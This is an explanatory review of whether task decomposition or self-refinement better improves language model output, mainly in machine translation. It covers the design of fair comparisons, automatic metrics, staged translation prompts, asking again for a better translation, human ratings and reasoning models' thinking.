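# Does Step-by-Step Decomposition Improve Language Model Output More Than Self-Refinement?

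## What are decomposition and self-refinement, and what makes a comparison fair?

Decomposition and self-refinement are two ways to get better output from a large language model without retraining it. Decomposition divides a task into named sub-tasks, which the model completes before or while producing the final output. In self-refinement, the model answers directly and then revises its answer without outside feedback. Human translators do both when they research a difficult text before drafting and revise the draft afterwards. Both methods often beat a single direct answer, but they also make the model generate more text. Extra computation can raise accuracy by itself, so a gain alone does not show that the sub-tasks or the revision caused it.

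A language model reads and produces text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. The input text is the prompt, and one round of prompt and output is a call. In a conversation, the software sends the model all earlier prompts and outputs along with each new prompt. In a separate call, the model receives only that call's prompt. To produce each token, the model computes a probability for each candidate and the software draws one, a step called sampling. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token. At higher temperatures, the same question can produce a different answer each time.

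### The methods on one translation

*Please Translate Again* (Wu, Aycock and Monz, 2025) uses the example of translating an English sentence about Amsterdam's canals, bicycles, summers and winters into Chinese. A direct answer is the translation a model returns in one call, without being asked to work in steps and without revising.

With a chain of thought, the model still makes only one call, but it writes intermediate steps before the translation, such as notes on how to translate "stunning summers". Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) named the technique in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Their prompts contained a few worked examples, each with a question, the steps and the answer, and the model imitated the pattern. They offered two different possible explanations for the gain. The steps let a model break up a problem, and they let it spend more computation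 on problems that need more steps. Direct answering is even harder to separate from chain of thought in a reasoning model, which is trained to write a long chain of thought without being told to, so its "direct" answer already contains steps.

A staged prompt splits a task into several calls in one conversation, each with a prompt written in advance. *Translating Step-by-Step* (Briakou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) bases its stages on studies of human translators. The model first researches the likely difficulties of the source text, then drafts, refines and proofreads a translation. Refining and proofreading are both forms of revision, so a gain from the whole sequence is weak evidence about the effect of decomposition unless the stages are also tested separately.

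Stages can also run as separate calls, in which case the designer must decide what information each call receives. *The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two older designs. Least-to-most prompting passes every earlier answer to later calls, while Decomposed Prompting gives each sub-task only its own question. If context were restricted as far as possible, the drafting call would receive notes on the Amsterdam sentence but not the sentence itself.

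The simplest form of self-refinement is to ask for a better translation after the first one, without giving a critique or dividing the task into stages. In the illustration by Wu and colleagues, the direct translation omits the word "beautiful" from the description of the canals, and asking again restores it.

The fuller version puts a written critique between the two attempts. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, gave it its standard form. The model writes an answer $y_0$. A second prompt asks the same model for feedback on that answer, and a third asks for a revision in light of the feedback. The loop repeats until a stopping condition holds, with a maximum of four rounds. Each revision has the full history in view:

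$$y_{t+1} = M(p_{\text{refine}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_0 \,\|\, fb_0 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, y_t \,\|\, fb_t)$$

Here $M$ is the model, $p_{\text{refine}}$ the revision prompt, $x$ the task, $fb_t$ the feedback on answer $y_t$, and the double bar joins texts end to end. The feedback should be specific (it identifies a phrase) and actionable (it proposes a change). Madaan and colleagues reported an average gain of about 20 points across seven tasks, compared with the same models answering once.

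Resampling drops revision altogether. The model answers the same question several times, independently, and a rule picks one of the answers. For questions with a short final answer the rule can be a majority vote, which Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, call self-consistency. With $m$ samples whose final answers are $a_1, \dots, a_m$, the vote returns

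$$\arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a),$$

the answer that occurs most often, whatever reasoning led to it. Two translations of one sentence will seldom match word for word, so a plain vote does not work for the Amsterdam example. *It's MBR All the Way Down* (2023) treats voting as a special case of minimum Bayes risk decoding, a family of methods that choose the candidate most consistent with all the others. That extends the idea to open-ended text, provided there is a good measure of how far two outputs agree.

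Prescribed steps are fairly common in working software. In *Prompts in the Wild*, Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2026) collected about 57,500 prompts from public code on GitHub and had a language model label the techniques in them. Instructions that lay out the steps made up 10.34% of all technique uses, compared with 0.56% for instructions that leave the model to find its own steps and more than 45% for assigning the model a role ("You are an expert..."). These are shares of technique uses, not of prompts. The collection stores each prompt as a separate entry, so stages spread over several calls would mostly go uncounted.

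### Staging and asking again in one notation

Wu and colleagues write a model's output as a sample, $O \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid I(x))$. The model with parameters $\theta$ assigns a probability to every possible output, given a prompt $I$ that may contain the source text $x$, and $O$ is one draw from that distribution. In a conversation, the text to the right of the bar also includes all earlier prompts and outputs, shortened here to $H_k$ for everything before call $k$. The left column below restates their equations for decomposition, translation and refinement, with subscripts $d$, $t$ and $f$. The right column uses the same notation for asking again, with $I_1$ for the first request and $I_a$ for the repeated one.

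| Call | Staged prompt | Asking again |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $O_d \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid I_d(x))$: notes on difficulties | $O_1 \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid I_1(x))$: first translation |
| 2 | $O_t \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid H_2, I_t(x))$: first translation | $O_2 \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid H_2, I_a(x))$: second translation |
| 3 | $O_f \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid H_3, I_f(x))$: second translation | $O_3 \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid H_3, I_a(x))$: third translation |

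Each row compares the same number of calls, but after three calls the staged prompt has produced two translations and asking again has produced three. Wu and colleagues add a fourth call to each method: proofreading for the staged prompt and one more request for asking again. They also include the whole conversation in the proofreading call, whereas the original four-stage method left it out.

The prompts also differ in other ways. The staged refinement prompt asks for "micro-level improvements" in fluency and does not repeat the English text. The asking-again prompt asks for a better translation and repeats the English text directly above the new attempt. If asking again does better, any of these differences could explain the result, as could the missing research stage.

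### What changes at once, and how to hold it still

Adding decomposition or self-refinement to a direct answer changes at least four things: the number of tokens generated, the number of attempts at the final output, the information available to the model, and the wording of the prompt. A fair comparison needs a separate control for each.

**Tokens generated.** Three rounds of critique and revision take seven calls: one answer, three critiques, and three rewrites. Mirzaei (2026) argues in *Sample More, Reflect Less* that the fair comparison for such a method is a vote over seven independent attempts. An invented example shows how much the choice of comparison can matter. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions, with a 60% chance of being right on each in a single call, and uses 300 tokens per call. Suppose also that critique and revision raise its score to 67.

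| Method | Calls per question | Tokens per question | Expected right out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 1 | 300 | 60 |
| Three rounds of critique and revision | 7 | 2,100 | 67 |
| Majority vote over seven answers | 7 | 2,100 | 71 |

Against one call, revision gains seven points. Against seven votes it loses four. The 67 is made up, but the 71 is arithmetic: the vote is right whenever at least four of the seven answers are, and if the answers are independent that has probability

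$$\sum_{k=4}^{7} \binom{7}{k}\, 0.6^k\, 0.4^{7-k} \approx 0.71.$$

But voting can also lower accuracy, because it amplifies whichever answer the model already favours. On questions where a single call is right only 40% of the time, the same formula gives the seven-vote majority a 29% chance of being right. Whether resampling does better with equal compute therefore has to be measured for each model and task.

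Mirzaei measures the accuracy of voting at different token counts by generating 16 chains of thought per question, drawing subsets of one to 16 chains, and taking a vote within each subset. Each method is then compared with the resulting accuracy curve at the number of tokens that method used. Matching tokens is stricter than matching calls because calls differ in length. With the smallest model on grade-school word problems, Self-Refine's seven calls averaged 1,784 tokens in total and a single sampled chain averaged 297, so the fair comparison was with a vote among about six chains rather than seven.

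Mirzaei counts only the tokens a model generates, which favours methods that reread a lot of text. When a model picks the best of eight of its own solutions, it processes 1.25 to 1.42 input tokens for every token it generates, compared with 0.22 to 0.37 for plain voting. Differences in temperature can also distort the comparison. Voting needs a temperature above 0 to get varied answers, while the revision methods in the same experiment ran at 0. Comparing one answer at temperature 0 with one sampled answer, which takes almost the same compute, shows how much of a difference comes from temperature alone.

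A direct answer makes one attempt at the final translation, while the four-stage prompt makes three. To control for this, researchers can remove one stage and keep the rest. Wu and colleagues can compare the draft written after the research stage with the direct translation. Both are first attempts, so the difference between them comes from the research. Madaan and colleagues similarly removed the critique and let the model keep revising, which is close to asking it again. Removing a stage also removes its tokens, so this control does not equalize token use.

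One way to deal with that is to replace the stage with a contentless placeholder of similar size. Wei and colleagues tried an early version in 2022. Their prompts had the model write a row of dots instead of reasoning steps, with one dot for each character in the equation the problem required. This gave the model room to compute without any reasoning steps to use.

A later stage in a decomposition pipeline may receive less information than a model answering directly, or it may receive the same information twice. Bu and colleagues isolate the effect of missing information by running one pipeline in two versions. In the strict version, each stage after the first receives only the previous stage's output. In the full version, it also receives the original problem. The stage prompts are identical in both versions. They call the difference in accuracy between the two versions the decomposition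 tax.

A fair comparison should control for showing the model the task again, since repetition alone can help. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) doubled the prompt for Gemini, GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models. With reasoning off, this improved accuracy in 47 of 70 tests and lowered it in none, without lengthening the outputs. With reasoning on, the effect was neutral to slightly positive. The proposed explanation is that these models process text from left to right, so they can use the end of a prompt when processing its beginning only if the prompt is repeated. Part of any advantage for asking again could therefore come from the second copy of the source text, which can be tested by including that copy in the staged prompt as well. Longer input might also help regardless of its content. Bu and colleagues control for this with a placebo that keeps the layout and word count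 of the original problem but blanks out all its words, or all but one.

**Wording of the request.** "Review and improve this draft" may lead a model to work differently from "answer this question", even if the draft is worthless. Ning, Li and Yu (2026), in *Revision or Re-Solving?*, built a design around that possibility, for pipelines in which one model revises another's draft. They measure accuracy under four conditions:

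- $x_1$: the first model answers directly.
- $x_2$: the second model receives that answer and reviews it.
- $x_3$: the second model answers the question afresh, with no draft.
- $x_4$: the second model receives the same review prompt as in $x_2$, but with an empty draft in the right format.

The total gain then splits exactly:

$$x_2 - x_1 = \underbrace{(x_2 - x_4)}_{\text{content}} + \underbrace{(x_4 - x_3)}_{\text{scaffold}} + \underbrace{(x_3 - x_1)}_{\text{re-solving}}$$

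Re-solving is the part of the gain that the second model would have achieved without the draft. The scaffold effect is what the review wording and a draft's format add, and the content effect is what the actual draft adds beyond that. For code, the empty draft is a stub that runs but solves nothing. For multiple-choice questions, it consists of two generic reasons and an answer letter. That draft is not quite empty, because a reviewing model might rely on the letter.

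In strict self-refinement, the same model writes the draft and revises it. Conditions $x_1$ and $x_3$ use the same prompt, so at the same settings they have the same expected accuracy, and the re-solving term is zero on average. Any real gain must then come from the draft or from how the revision request is worded.

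## Does a staged prompt translate better than asking again?

*Translating Step-by-Step* reports that each stage of its four-stage prompt, including the research stage, improves a translation. Wu and colleagues ran the same stages on two other models and found that the research stage added little, and that simply asking for a better translation worked about as well as the full sequence, or better. Both papers rely on automatic scores, so the comparison depends on what those scores measure.

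### How automatic metrics score a translation

The oldest metrics compare a translation with a reference, which is a human translation of the same text. BLEU counts the word sequences the two share, and chrF counts the character sequences they share. These string metrics give a low score to a good translation that uses different words from the reference.

Newer metrics are neural networks trained on human quality ratings to predict a rating for each translation. Lower scores are better on MetricX, which was developed at Google, while higher scores are better on COMET, XCOMET and CometKiwi. COMET uses the source text, the translation and a reference. CometKiwi doesn't use a reference, so a flawed one cannot distort its score. MetricX-23, the version in both papers, has one variant with a reference and one without.

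Small differences in metric scores are weak evidence that one system translates better than another. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) compared metric scores with human judgements for 6,530 pairs of translation systems. When two systems differed by 0.10 points on COMET-22, people agreed with the metric about which was better 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. Agreement rose to roughly 70% at a difference of 0.35 points and to 90% at 0.94 points. Almost none of the systems were large language models, so these thresholds are only a rough guide here. The study gives no thresholds for MetricX.

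Neural metrics can also miss errors. In *MetricX-24*, Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) trained the next version of MetricX on extra artificial examples of bad translations. Some were fluent but unrelated to the source, and others left content out. The aim was to make the metric more robust to such errors, which suggests that MetricX-23 was weaker on them. A revision that reads well but loses some of the meaning may therefore score better than it should in both papers.

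### What each of the four stages adds

In the research step, *Translating Step-by-Step* prompts the model to find idiomatic expressions that it cannot translate word for word. The model then drafts a translation, with instructions to stay close to the meaning of the source and leave nothing out, and refines the draft, with instructions to make small changes that improve fluency. Proofreading takes place in a new conversation, where the model receives the source, the draft and the refined version and checks grammar, spelling, terminology and meaning. The fresh start imitates a human proofreader who comes back to a text after a break.

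Briakou and colleagues ran these prompts on Gemini 1.5 Pro at temperature 0. Their texts came from WMT, an annual machine translation conference that publishes shared test sets. They joined neighbouring segments into documents of up to 250 English words, because the metrics cut off longer inputs. The 2023 texts, which they used to develop the prompts, made 192 documents averaging 178 words. The model translated these into seven languages.

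They also tested different combinations of stages on the 2023 documents. Four of these combinations use the same drafting prompt and differ only in whether research comes before drafting and refinement after it. The table gives their average scores on the reference-based variant of MetricX-23, where lower is better.

| | Without refinement | With refinement |
|---|---|---|
| **Without research** | 3.22 | 2.47 |
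| **With research** | 2.64 | 2.16 |

Research lowers the score by 0.58 points without refinement and by 0.31 with it. Refinement lowers the score by 0.75 without research and by 0.48 with it. Both stages therefore help this model, and refinement helps more. Their effects overlap, since together they lower the score by 1.06 points, not the 1.33 expected if they were independent. One plausible reason is that both stages can fix the same problem, such as an idiom that a plain draft renders literally.

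The drafting prompt makes little difference. Without research, its draft scored 3.22, against 3.25 for a direct translation with an ordinary prompt. The gain credited to research therefore did not come from the prompt's instruction to stay faithful to the source.

The table also allows a comparison at equal numbers of calls, since research followed by a draft and a draft followed by refinement each take two. Refinement scores better by 0.17 points on average and in five of the seven languages, although the margin for Russian is only 0.02. Research scores better for Czech and Japanese. The reference-free variant of MetricX-23 gives the same order: 3.94 for the draft alone, 3.49 with research, 3.25 with refinement and 2.93 with both.

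Briakou and colleagues did not compare the three-call combination with a draft followed by two rounds of refinement, so some of the 0.31 points that research adds to a refined translation might have come from any third call. The fourth call, proofreading, lowered the average from 2.16 to 2.06, and only Ukrainian clearly benefited from it.

On the 2024 test set, which covers nine languages, the direct translation scored 3.04. The score fell to 2.58 after research and drafting, 2.24 after refinement and 2.20 after proofreading. Research seems to improve the score more than refinement does, by 0.46 points compared with 0.34. But research came first, so it gets credit for any gain that either stage could have produced, and there was no version without research to correct for this.

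One of the researchers, a native speaker of Chinese, also read a few translations with large gains or losses. In a post about making miniature figures, a user had written "cheeked up". The direct translation incorrectly rendered this as blushing, and even the human reference incorrectly rendered it as talking nonsense. The research notes defined it as slang for fuller cheeks, and the draft used that meaning. The research stage also produced false alarms, such as flagging "a bit dazed" as hard to translate, although a literal Chinese version works well. Refinement made mistakes too. In one text, it added a detail about touching a bruise that was not in the source.

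### Asking again for a better translation

Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash on the 2024 WMT texts, with references that professional translators had corrected. Both models translated 960 English segments into Czech, French, German, Hebrew, Japanese, Russian, Ukrainian and Chinese. The researchers then joined the segments into 221 paragraphs of up to 150 words and repeated the experiment. The staged prompt and asking again each used four calls.

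These are the average MetricX-23 scores for paragraphs after each call, again with a reference:

| Model and method | Call 1 | Call 2 | Call 3 | Call 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, staged prompt | notes only | 7.62 | 6.86 | 6.69 |
| GPT-4o-mini, asking again | 7.93 | 6.58 | 6.27 | 6.22 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, staged prompt | notes only | 6.56 | 5.50 | 5.37 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, asking again | 6.78 | 5.47 | 5.49 | 5.48 |

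The first translation scores higher with research than without it, by 0.31 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.22 for Gemini. Asking again once improves the direct translation by 1.35 and 1.31 points respectively, several times as much with the same number of calls.

COMET-22 shows a similar gap on paragraphs. For GPT-4o-mini, research raises the score from 81.67 to 81.86, while asking again raises it to 83.76. By the thresholds of Kocmi and colleagues, people would agree with the metric about 60% of the time on a difference the size of the research gain, and more than 95% of the time on one the size of the gain from asking again. Gemini gains 0.21 points from research and 1.54 from asking again, which correspond to similar rates of agreement.

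Results for single segments are less consistent. Gemini's direct segment translations score 84.44 on COMET-22, higher than anything either method produces afterwards. Asking again lowers the score to 84.32, then 83.89, then 83.46. On MetricX-23, however, the same segments improve clearly after the first repeated request, from 2.78 to 2.33 (lower is better). One result also favours research. On Gemini's paragraphs, the draft written after research has the highest CometKiwi score, 67.94, compared with 67.71 after asking again once.

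The answer also depends on how one counts steps. Wu and colleagues mainly compare the second translation from each method, which takes three calls with the staged prompt and two with asking again. Their full results allow other pairings, each with eight average scores (four metrics at two text lengths). The table shows how many of the eight favour asking again.

| What the methods have in common | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
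|---|---|---|
| Two calls each | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Three calls each | 8 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Four calls each | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Two translations each | 8 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Three translations each | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

For GPT-4o-mini, asking again works better than the staged prompt in every comparison. A single repeated request beats the full four-stage prompt on all eight scores, with half the calls. For Gemini, asking again is better only at the start. With repeated requests, its translations stop improving after the first one and get worse on most metrics, while the staged prompt keeps producing small gains. The eight scores are not independent, because the four metrics rate the same translations and the paragraphs consist of the same segments.

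Compared with asking Gemini again only once, the complete staged prompt is ahead on seven of the eight scores and level on the other, but it uses four calls instead of two. Seven of the eight differences are 0.12 points or less, and the largest is 0.53 points, on XCOMET for paragraphs. Wu and colleagues suggest that letting the process stop early might improve results.

### Do better translations follow the research notes more closely?

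A small average effect could mean that the model ignores its research notes, or that it uses them and they help about as often as they harm. Wu and colleagues designed a second experiment to find out. For each English segment they took two translations by GPT-4o-mini, a direct one and a draft written after research. They then gave both translations and the notes to GPT-4o, which acted as a judge in three steps:

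- It listed the main differences between the two translations.
- It decided, for each difference, whether the notes covered it.
- It counted how many of the choices in each translation matched the notes.

The direct translation is the baseline. The model wrote it without seeing any notes, so any match with them is a coincidence. The researchers call the draft faithful to the notes if it matches them more often than the direct translation does, unfaithful if it matches them less often, and neutral if the counts are equal.

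They also sorted the segments into three groups by comparing the draft's COMET score with the direct translation's: improved (more than 0.5 points higher), degraded (more than 0.5 points lower) and comparable (the rest). In all three groups, far more drafts were faithful than unfaithful, so the notes do shape the translation. But the proportion of faithful drafts was about the same in the degraded group as in the improved one, so following the notes closely did not make a translation more likely to improve.

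Wu and colleagues tentatively suggest that the notes contain mistakes as well as useful information, and that both carry over into the draft. They also see no obvious reason for the notes to help, since the same model writes the notes and the translation. In mathematics, where written steps do help, intermediate results feed into the final answer, whereas translation may depend more on understanding the text as a whole.

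The "cheeked up" example is a reason to doubt the strongest form of that argument. Gemini 1.5 Pro could explain the phrase when asked, but mistranslated it when translating directly. A model can evidently know something and fail to use it, in which case a research stage can help. The second experiment suggests that, at least for GPT-4o-mini, such cases are offset by others in which the notes make the draft worse. However, that experiment used only one judge, and COMET's errors will have put some segments in the wrong group, which would make the groups look more alike than they are.

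### Why the two papers disagree

Text length doesn't seem to explain the difference between the two studies' results. Briakou and colleagues found during development that the method worked better on whole documents than on segments, but the scores followed the same pattern when they repeated their 2024 test with documents of at most 150 words, the limit Wu and colleagues used: 2.85 for direct translation, 2.42 after research and drafting, 2.08 after refinement and 2.05 after proofreading.

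The languages differ too. Hindi, for example, benefited a great deal from research in the first paper and does not appear in the second. The 2024 tests in the two papers have six languages in common: Chinese, Czech, German, Japanese, Russian and Ukrainian. Averaging the published MetricX-23 scores over just those six, with the 150-word limit in both papers, gives the following:

| Model | Direct | After research and drafting | After refinement | Share of the gain present before refinement |
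|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2.62 | 2.29 | 1.98 | 52% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.43 | 7.11 | 6.48 | 34% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.34 | 6.22 | 5.19 | 11% |

The two papers used different sizes of the MetricX-23 network, so their raw scores are not comparable across rows. Shares of the gain are more comparable. The research stage accounts for about half of the three-call gain with Gemini 1.5 Pro and much less with the other two models. The disagreement therefore remains when the languages, length limit, stages and metric family are the same.

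That leaves the model as the most likely cause. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash are both low-cost models, and Gemini 1.5 Pro may write more reliable notes. Briakou and colleagues also developed their prompts on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could give the staged method an advantage there that it loses on other models. They say the method still needs testing on those. Neither team tested the bare request for a better translation on Gemini 1.5 Pro, so there is no direct comparison. The closest result comes from the 2023 documents, where a direct translation followed by the fluency prompt scored 2.54, and research, drafting and refinement together scored 2.16 with one more call.

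Both papers used the same research and drafting prompts, so prompt wording probably explains less of their disagreement over research. It matters more when comparing refinement with asking again, because the refinement prompt is narrower and the request to translate again also repeats the source text. With GPT-4o-mini, the second translation scores 6.58 after asking again and 6.86 after staged refinement, even though the staged version starts from a slightly better draft. Neither team tried the request to translate again on a researched draft, which would show whether the wording or the research notes caused the difference.

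Neither paper includes a plain resampling control either, such as four independent translations with a metric to choose among them. The closest test in *Translating Step-by-Step* is a comparison with an older method called MAPS. In MAPS the model writes three candidate translations, each guided by a different kind of note, and a reference-free metric chooses one. The complete staged prompt scored better in all three languages tested:

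| Method, with Gemini 1.5 Pro | German | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPS, best of three candidates | 1.91 | 3.25 | 2.19 |
| Research and drafting only | 1.75 | 3.32 | 1.94 |
| All four stages | 1.27 | 2.75 | 1.73 |

This is fairly good evidence that revision helps in a way that choosing among three drafts does not. The evidence about research is weaker, since the researched draft and MAPS were statistically indistinguishable. Because every MAPS candidate depends on notes, the comparison also doesn't show how well several direct translations would do.

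### What human readers prefer

Neither team asked people to rate the translations. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024) did, in *Iterative Translation Refinement with Large Language Models*, which tested an earlier form of asking again. They gave GPT-3.5 a source sentence and its translation and asked for a better translation, up to four times. Each request was a separate call, so that the model would not see that it had written the previous translation. They used 200 test items for each language direction.

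The string metrics fell, sometimes sharply. For German to English, BLEU dropped from 30.90 to 23.14, while reference-based COMET, multiplied by 100, fell only from 86.06 to 85.25. For English to German, BLEU dropped from 25.39 to 22.35, while COMET rose from 84.27 to 84.78. These figures slightly overstate the benefit of refinement, because Chen and colleagues reported whichever round scored best on reference-free COMET.

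Native speakers then compared 50 pairs of translations in each direction between English and German and between English and Chinese, choosing the more fluent and natural version without seeing the source. They preferred the refined translation in all four directions. Bilingual readers, who did see the source, also preferred it for overall quality in both directions between English and Chinese. The refined versions in this test came from a prompt that called the earlier translation "bad" regardless of its quality, so the result may not fully carry over to a neutral request to improve.

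The lower BLEU scores therefore seem to reflect new wording more than worse translation. *Translating Step-by-Step* shows the same pattern in chrF, where higher is better. On the 2023 documents, the draft alone scored 59.65 and the researched draft 58.71, and refinement lowered these scores to 56.17 and 55.34. Judged by chrF alone, both stages do harm and refinement does more, the reverse of the MetricX result. Kocmi and colleagues advise against using string metrics to compare unrelated systems, because a lead of two BLEU points between such systems predicted human preference only about 55% of the time.

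In the GPT-3.5 experiment, a useful second pass depended on both the source text and a reasonable first attempt. When the model had to paraphrase the translation without seeing the source, all the scores fell. When the first round started from a random sentence instead of a translation, the final COMET score was lower than with ordinary refinement in three of four translation directions.

### The staged prompt on long documents

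No text in the two main papers was longer than 250 words. Wu and colleagues concede that the research step might be more useful for documents of many paragraphs, where notes could keep names and technical terms consistent. This is plausible, because the model usually followed its notes in their second experiment.

Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, tested the staged prompt on literary texts in chunks of about 2,000 words. They paid professional translators to judge the results in seven language directions, covering more than a million translated words. The translators marked every error and its severity without knowing which system had produced each text, and the researchers turned the marks into a quality score. The table shows how much each method changed that score compared with the direct translation. Positive numbers mean improvement.

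| Model | General request to improve | Critique, then revision | Four-stage prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +12.2 | +8.4 | −3.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | +4.4 | +3.3 | −1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +7.8 | +1.7 | −4.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | +5.6 | +5.5 | −7.2 |

With all four models, the general request did best and the staged prompt did worse than a direct translation. The drop was largest for GPT-5.2, which is much newer than the models in the earlier papers, so a stronger model is evidently not enough to make the staged prompt work on long texts.

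The two methods did not use equal amounts of computation, however. In the pipeline that Tan and colleagues recommend, the model translates the whole document, then revises it one segment at a time for up to four rounds, with the full source and translation in view. The staged prompt rewrites a whole chunk at each stage. In automatic tests, most models changed little when they revised a whole document at once, often less than 5% of the words, and the gains were smaller or less reliable. Some of the general request's lead may therefore come from working in small pieces and making many more calls. That would not explain why the staged prompt scored below a single direct translation.

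Much of the staged prompt's loss was in accuracy, which covers errors such as mistranslations and omissions. The human accuracy score fell by between 2.1 and 6.0 points, depending on the model. The translators rated only the final output of the four stages, so we can't tell from their scores which stage caused the loss. An automatic judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did score the intermediate drafts, on a scale where 100 is best. The draft after research scored 86.4 with DeepSeek-V3, slightly above the direct translation at 85.7, but 83.9 with GPT-4o, well below the direct translation at 86.4.

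The human and automatic scores also conflict for DeepSeek-V3's translations. The complete staged prompt raised the automatic judge's score by 1.4 points but lowered the human score by 4.2 points. This does not overturn the gains reported in *Translating Step-by-Step*, which used a different kind of metric, MetricX, and much shorter texts. But it is a good reason to want human ratings before relying on those gains.

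Human readers also found that general revision improves fluency more than accuracy. In a separate test with DeepSeek-V3, professional translators compared passages of 200 to 300 words before and after four rounds of revision. They preferred the revised passage for fluency in 76.5% of cases and the original in 2.0%, and called the rest ties. They preferred the revised passage for accuracy in 50.0% of cases and the original in 15.7%. The accuracy gain came almost entirely from Spanish. In German, they preferred the revised passage in only 14 of the 27 comparisons that were not ties.

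The human ratings show no sign that the staged prompt made names and terms more consistent. Tan and colleagues combined style and terminology in one score. The staged prompt changed that score by +1.4, −0.1, −1.0 and −1.8 points for the four models in the table, while the general request raised it by 3.7 to 6.6 points. But the research prompt asked only for idiomatic expressions, not for a list of characters, places or recurring terms, so the idea that notes could keep a long translation consistent still needs a direct test.

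## Do reasoning models translate better when they think first or when they revise?

Reasoning models translate about equally well either way, judging by automatic scores. Thinking before a direct translation raises the score slightly in some studies and lowers it slightly in others. Revising a draft with thinking switched on gains about as much as thinking first, but requires an extra model call.

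Researchers usually call a reasoning model's chain of thought "thinking" and the text of it a trace. Thinking can be turned on or off in many reasoning models, so researchers can compare a model with itself. This comparison avoids the differences in wording and number of attempts that complicated the comparison between staged prompts and asking again. The two settings still use different numbers of tokens, because a model can write more than ten times as much text when it thinks.

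### Thinking before a direct translation

Zebaze, Bawden and Sagot (2025), in *LLM Reasoning for Machine Translation*, tested six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on sentences from the multilingual test set FLORES-200. The models translated from English into ten languages, including French, Japanese and Kazakh. In one condition, a model could think for up to 3,500 tokens. In the other, the researchers added an empty thinking block to the prompt so that the model translated immediately.

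Translations with and without thinking usually differed by less than 0.5 points on MetricX-24, which runs from 0 (best) to 25. Those without thinking scored slightly better. The largest model had one of the bigger gaps in Kazakh, where it scored 9.54 with thinking and 8.39 without. Changing the temperature didn't affect the comparison.

*Unlocking Reasoning Capability on Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (Rajaee, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) found a more consistent loss. The study tested four models on nine target languages from WMT24++, an expanded version of the 2024 WMT test set. The table shows average XCOMET scores, where higher is better, and a rough count of how often each trace considered an alternative.

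| Model | Without thinking | With thinking | Alternatives per trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command A Reasoning | 78.3 | 77.3 | 1.56 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 80.4 | 80.1 | 0.006 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.7 | 74.9 | 0.107 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.9 | 78.6 | 0.012 |

About two thirds of DeepSeek-R1's loss came from Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Its Chinese score fell from 79.3 to 70.4, while its French score fell by only 0.7. The only gain in the experiment was half a point, for Claude 4 Opus in Farsi.

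Rajaee and colleagues blame the linear form of the traces. The models split the source into segments and translated them in order, hardly ever going back to change a translation or try another one. In mathematics, by contrast, reasoning models often backtrack. The count in the table is crude, since it only includes the words "Wait" and "Alternatively". A higher count also didn't always mean a smaller loss. Command A Reasoning considered by far the most alternatives and lost more than Claude 4 Opus, which considered almost none.

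In *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation*, Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2026) got the opposite result on direct translation. They also used WMT24++, but tested two Qwen3 models and two from Google's newer Gemma 4 family on 54 target languages and regional variants. Thinking improved the average MetricX-24 score of all four models by 0.13 to 0.39 points.

Other recent results are similar. *M-GATE* (2026) compared models with and without reasoning in 27 pairings, and translations were better with reasoning in every one. *The Price of Reasoning* (2026) tested translation models trained with thinking either on or off. Turning thinking on during translation raised COMET scores in both cases.

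### Do the model, language or metric explain the conflict?

Qwen3-32B appears in both the FLORES-200 and the 54-language experiments, and both teams scored it with the same large, reference-based version of MetricX-24, so the effect of thinking can be compared language by language. Positive numbers below mean that thinking improved the score.

| Qwen3-32B, from English into | FLORES-200 | WMT24++ |
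|---|---|---|
| Czech | −0.06 | +0.35 |
| Finnish | −0.20 | +0.16 |
| French | −0.01 | +0.52 |
| German | −0.02 | +0.02 |
| Lithuanian | −0.83 | +0.55 |
| Spanish | +0.05 | +2.01 |

Even with the same model, language and metric, the effect of thinking changes sign between the two experiments in five of these six languages. It also changes sign for Turkish, while Japanese translations get slightly worse with thinking in both experiments. So none of these three factors can fully explain the disagreement.

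The texts and prompts are more likely causes. The FLORES-200 items are single sentences, while WMT24++ has news, fiction, social media posts and speech transcripts, and Marmonier and colleagues included the surrounding document in each prompt. A model may benefit more from thinking when it has context. Marmonier and colleagues also told the model in the prompt either that it could reflect first or that it must not, so the wording changed when thinking was turned on or off.

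Some of the WMT24++ gain from thinking may not reflect better translation. Without thinking, Qwen3-32B scored 5.09 in Spanish, worse than the smaller Qwen3-8B at 3.88 (lower is better). Larger Qwen3 models normally translate better, so the 32B score looks like the result of a batch of failed outputs that thinking happened to prevent.

Text type can't be the whole explanation either, because Rajaee and colleagues found losses on WMT24++. Their models were different and mostly older, and they used XCOMET instead of MetricX. No one has yet scored the same outputs with both metrics, so we can't tell how much the models and the metric each contributed.

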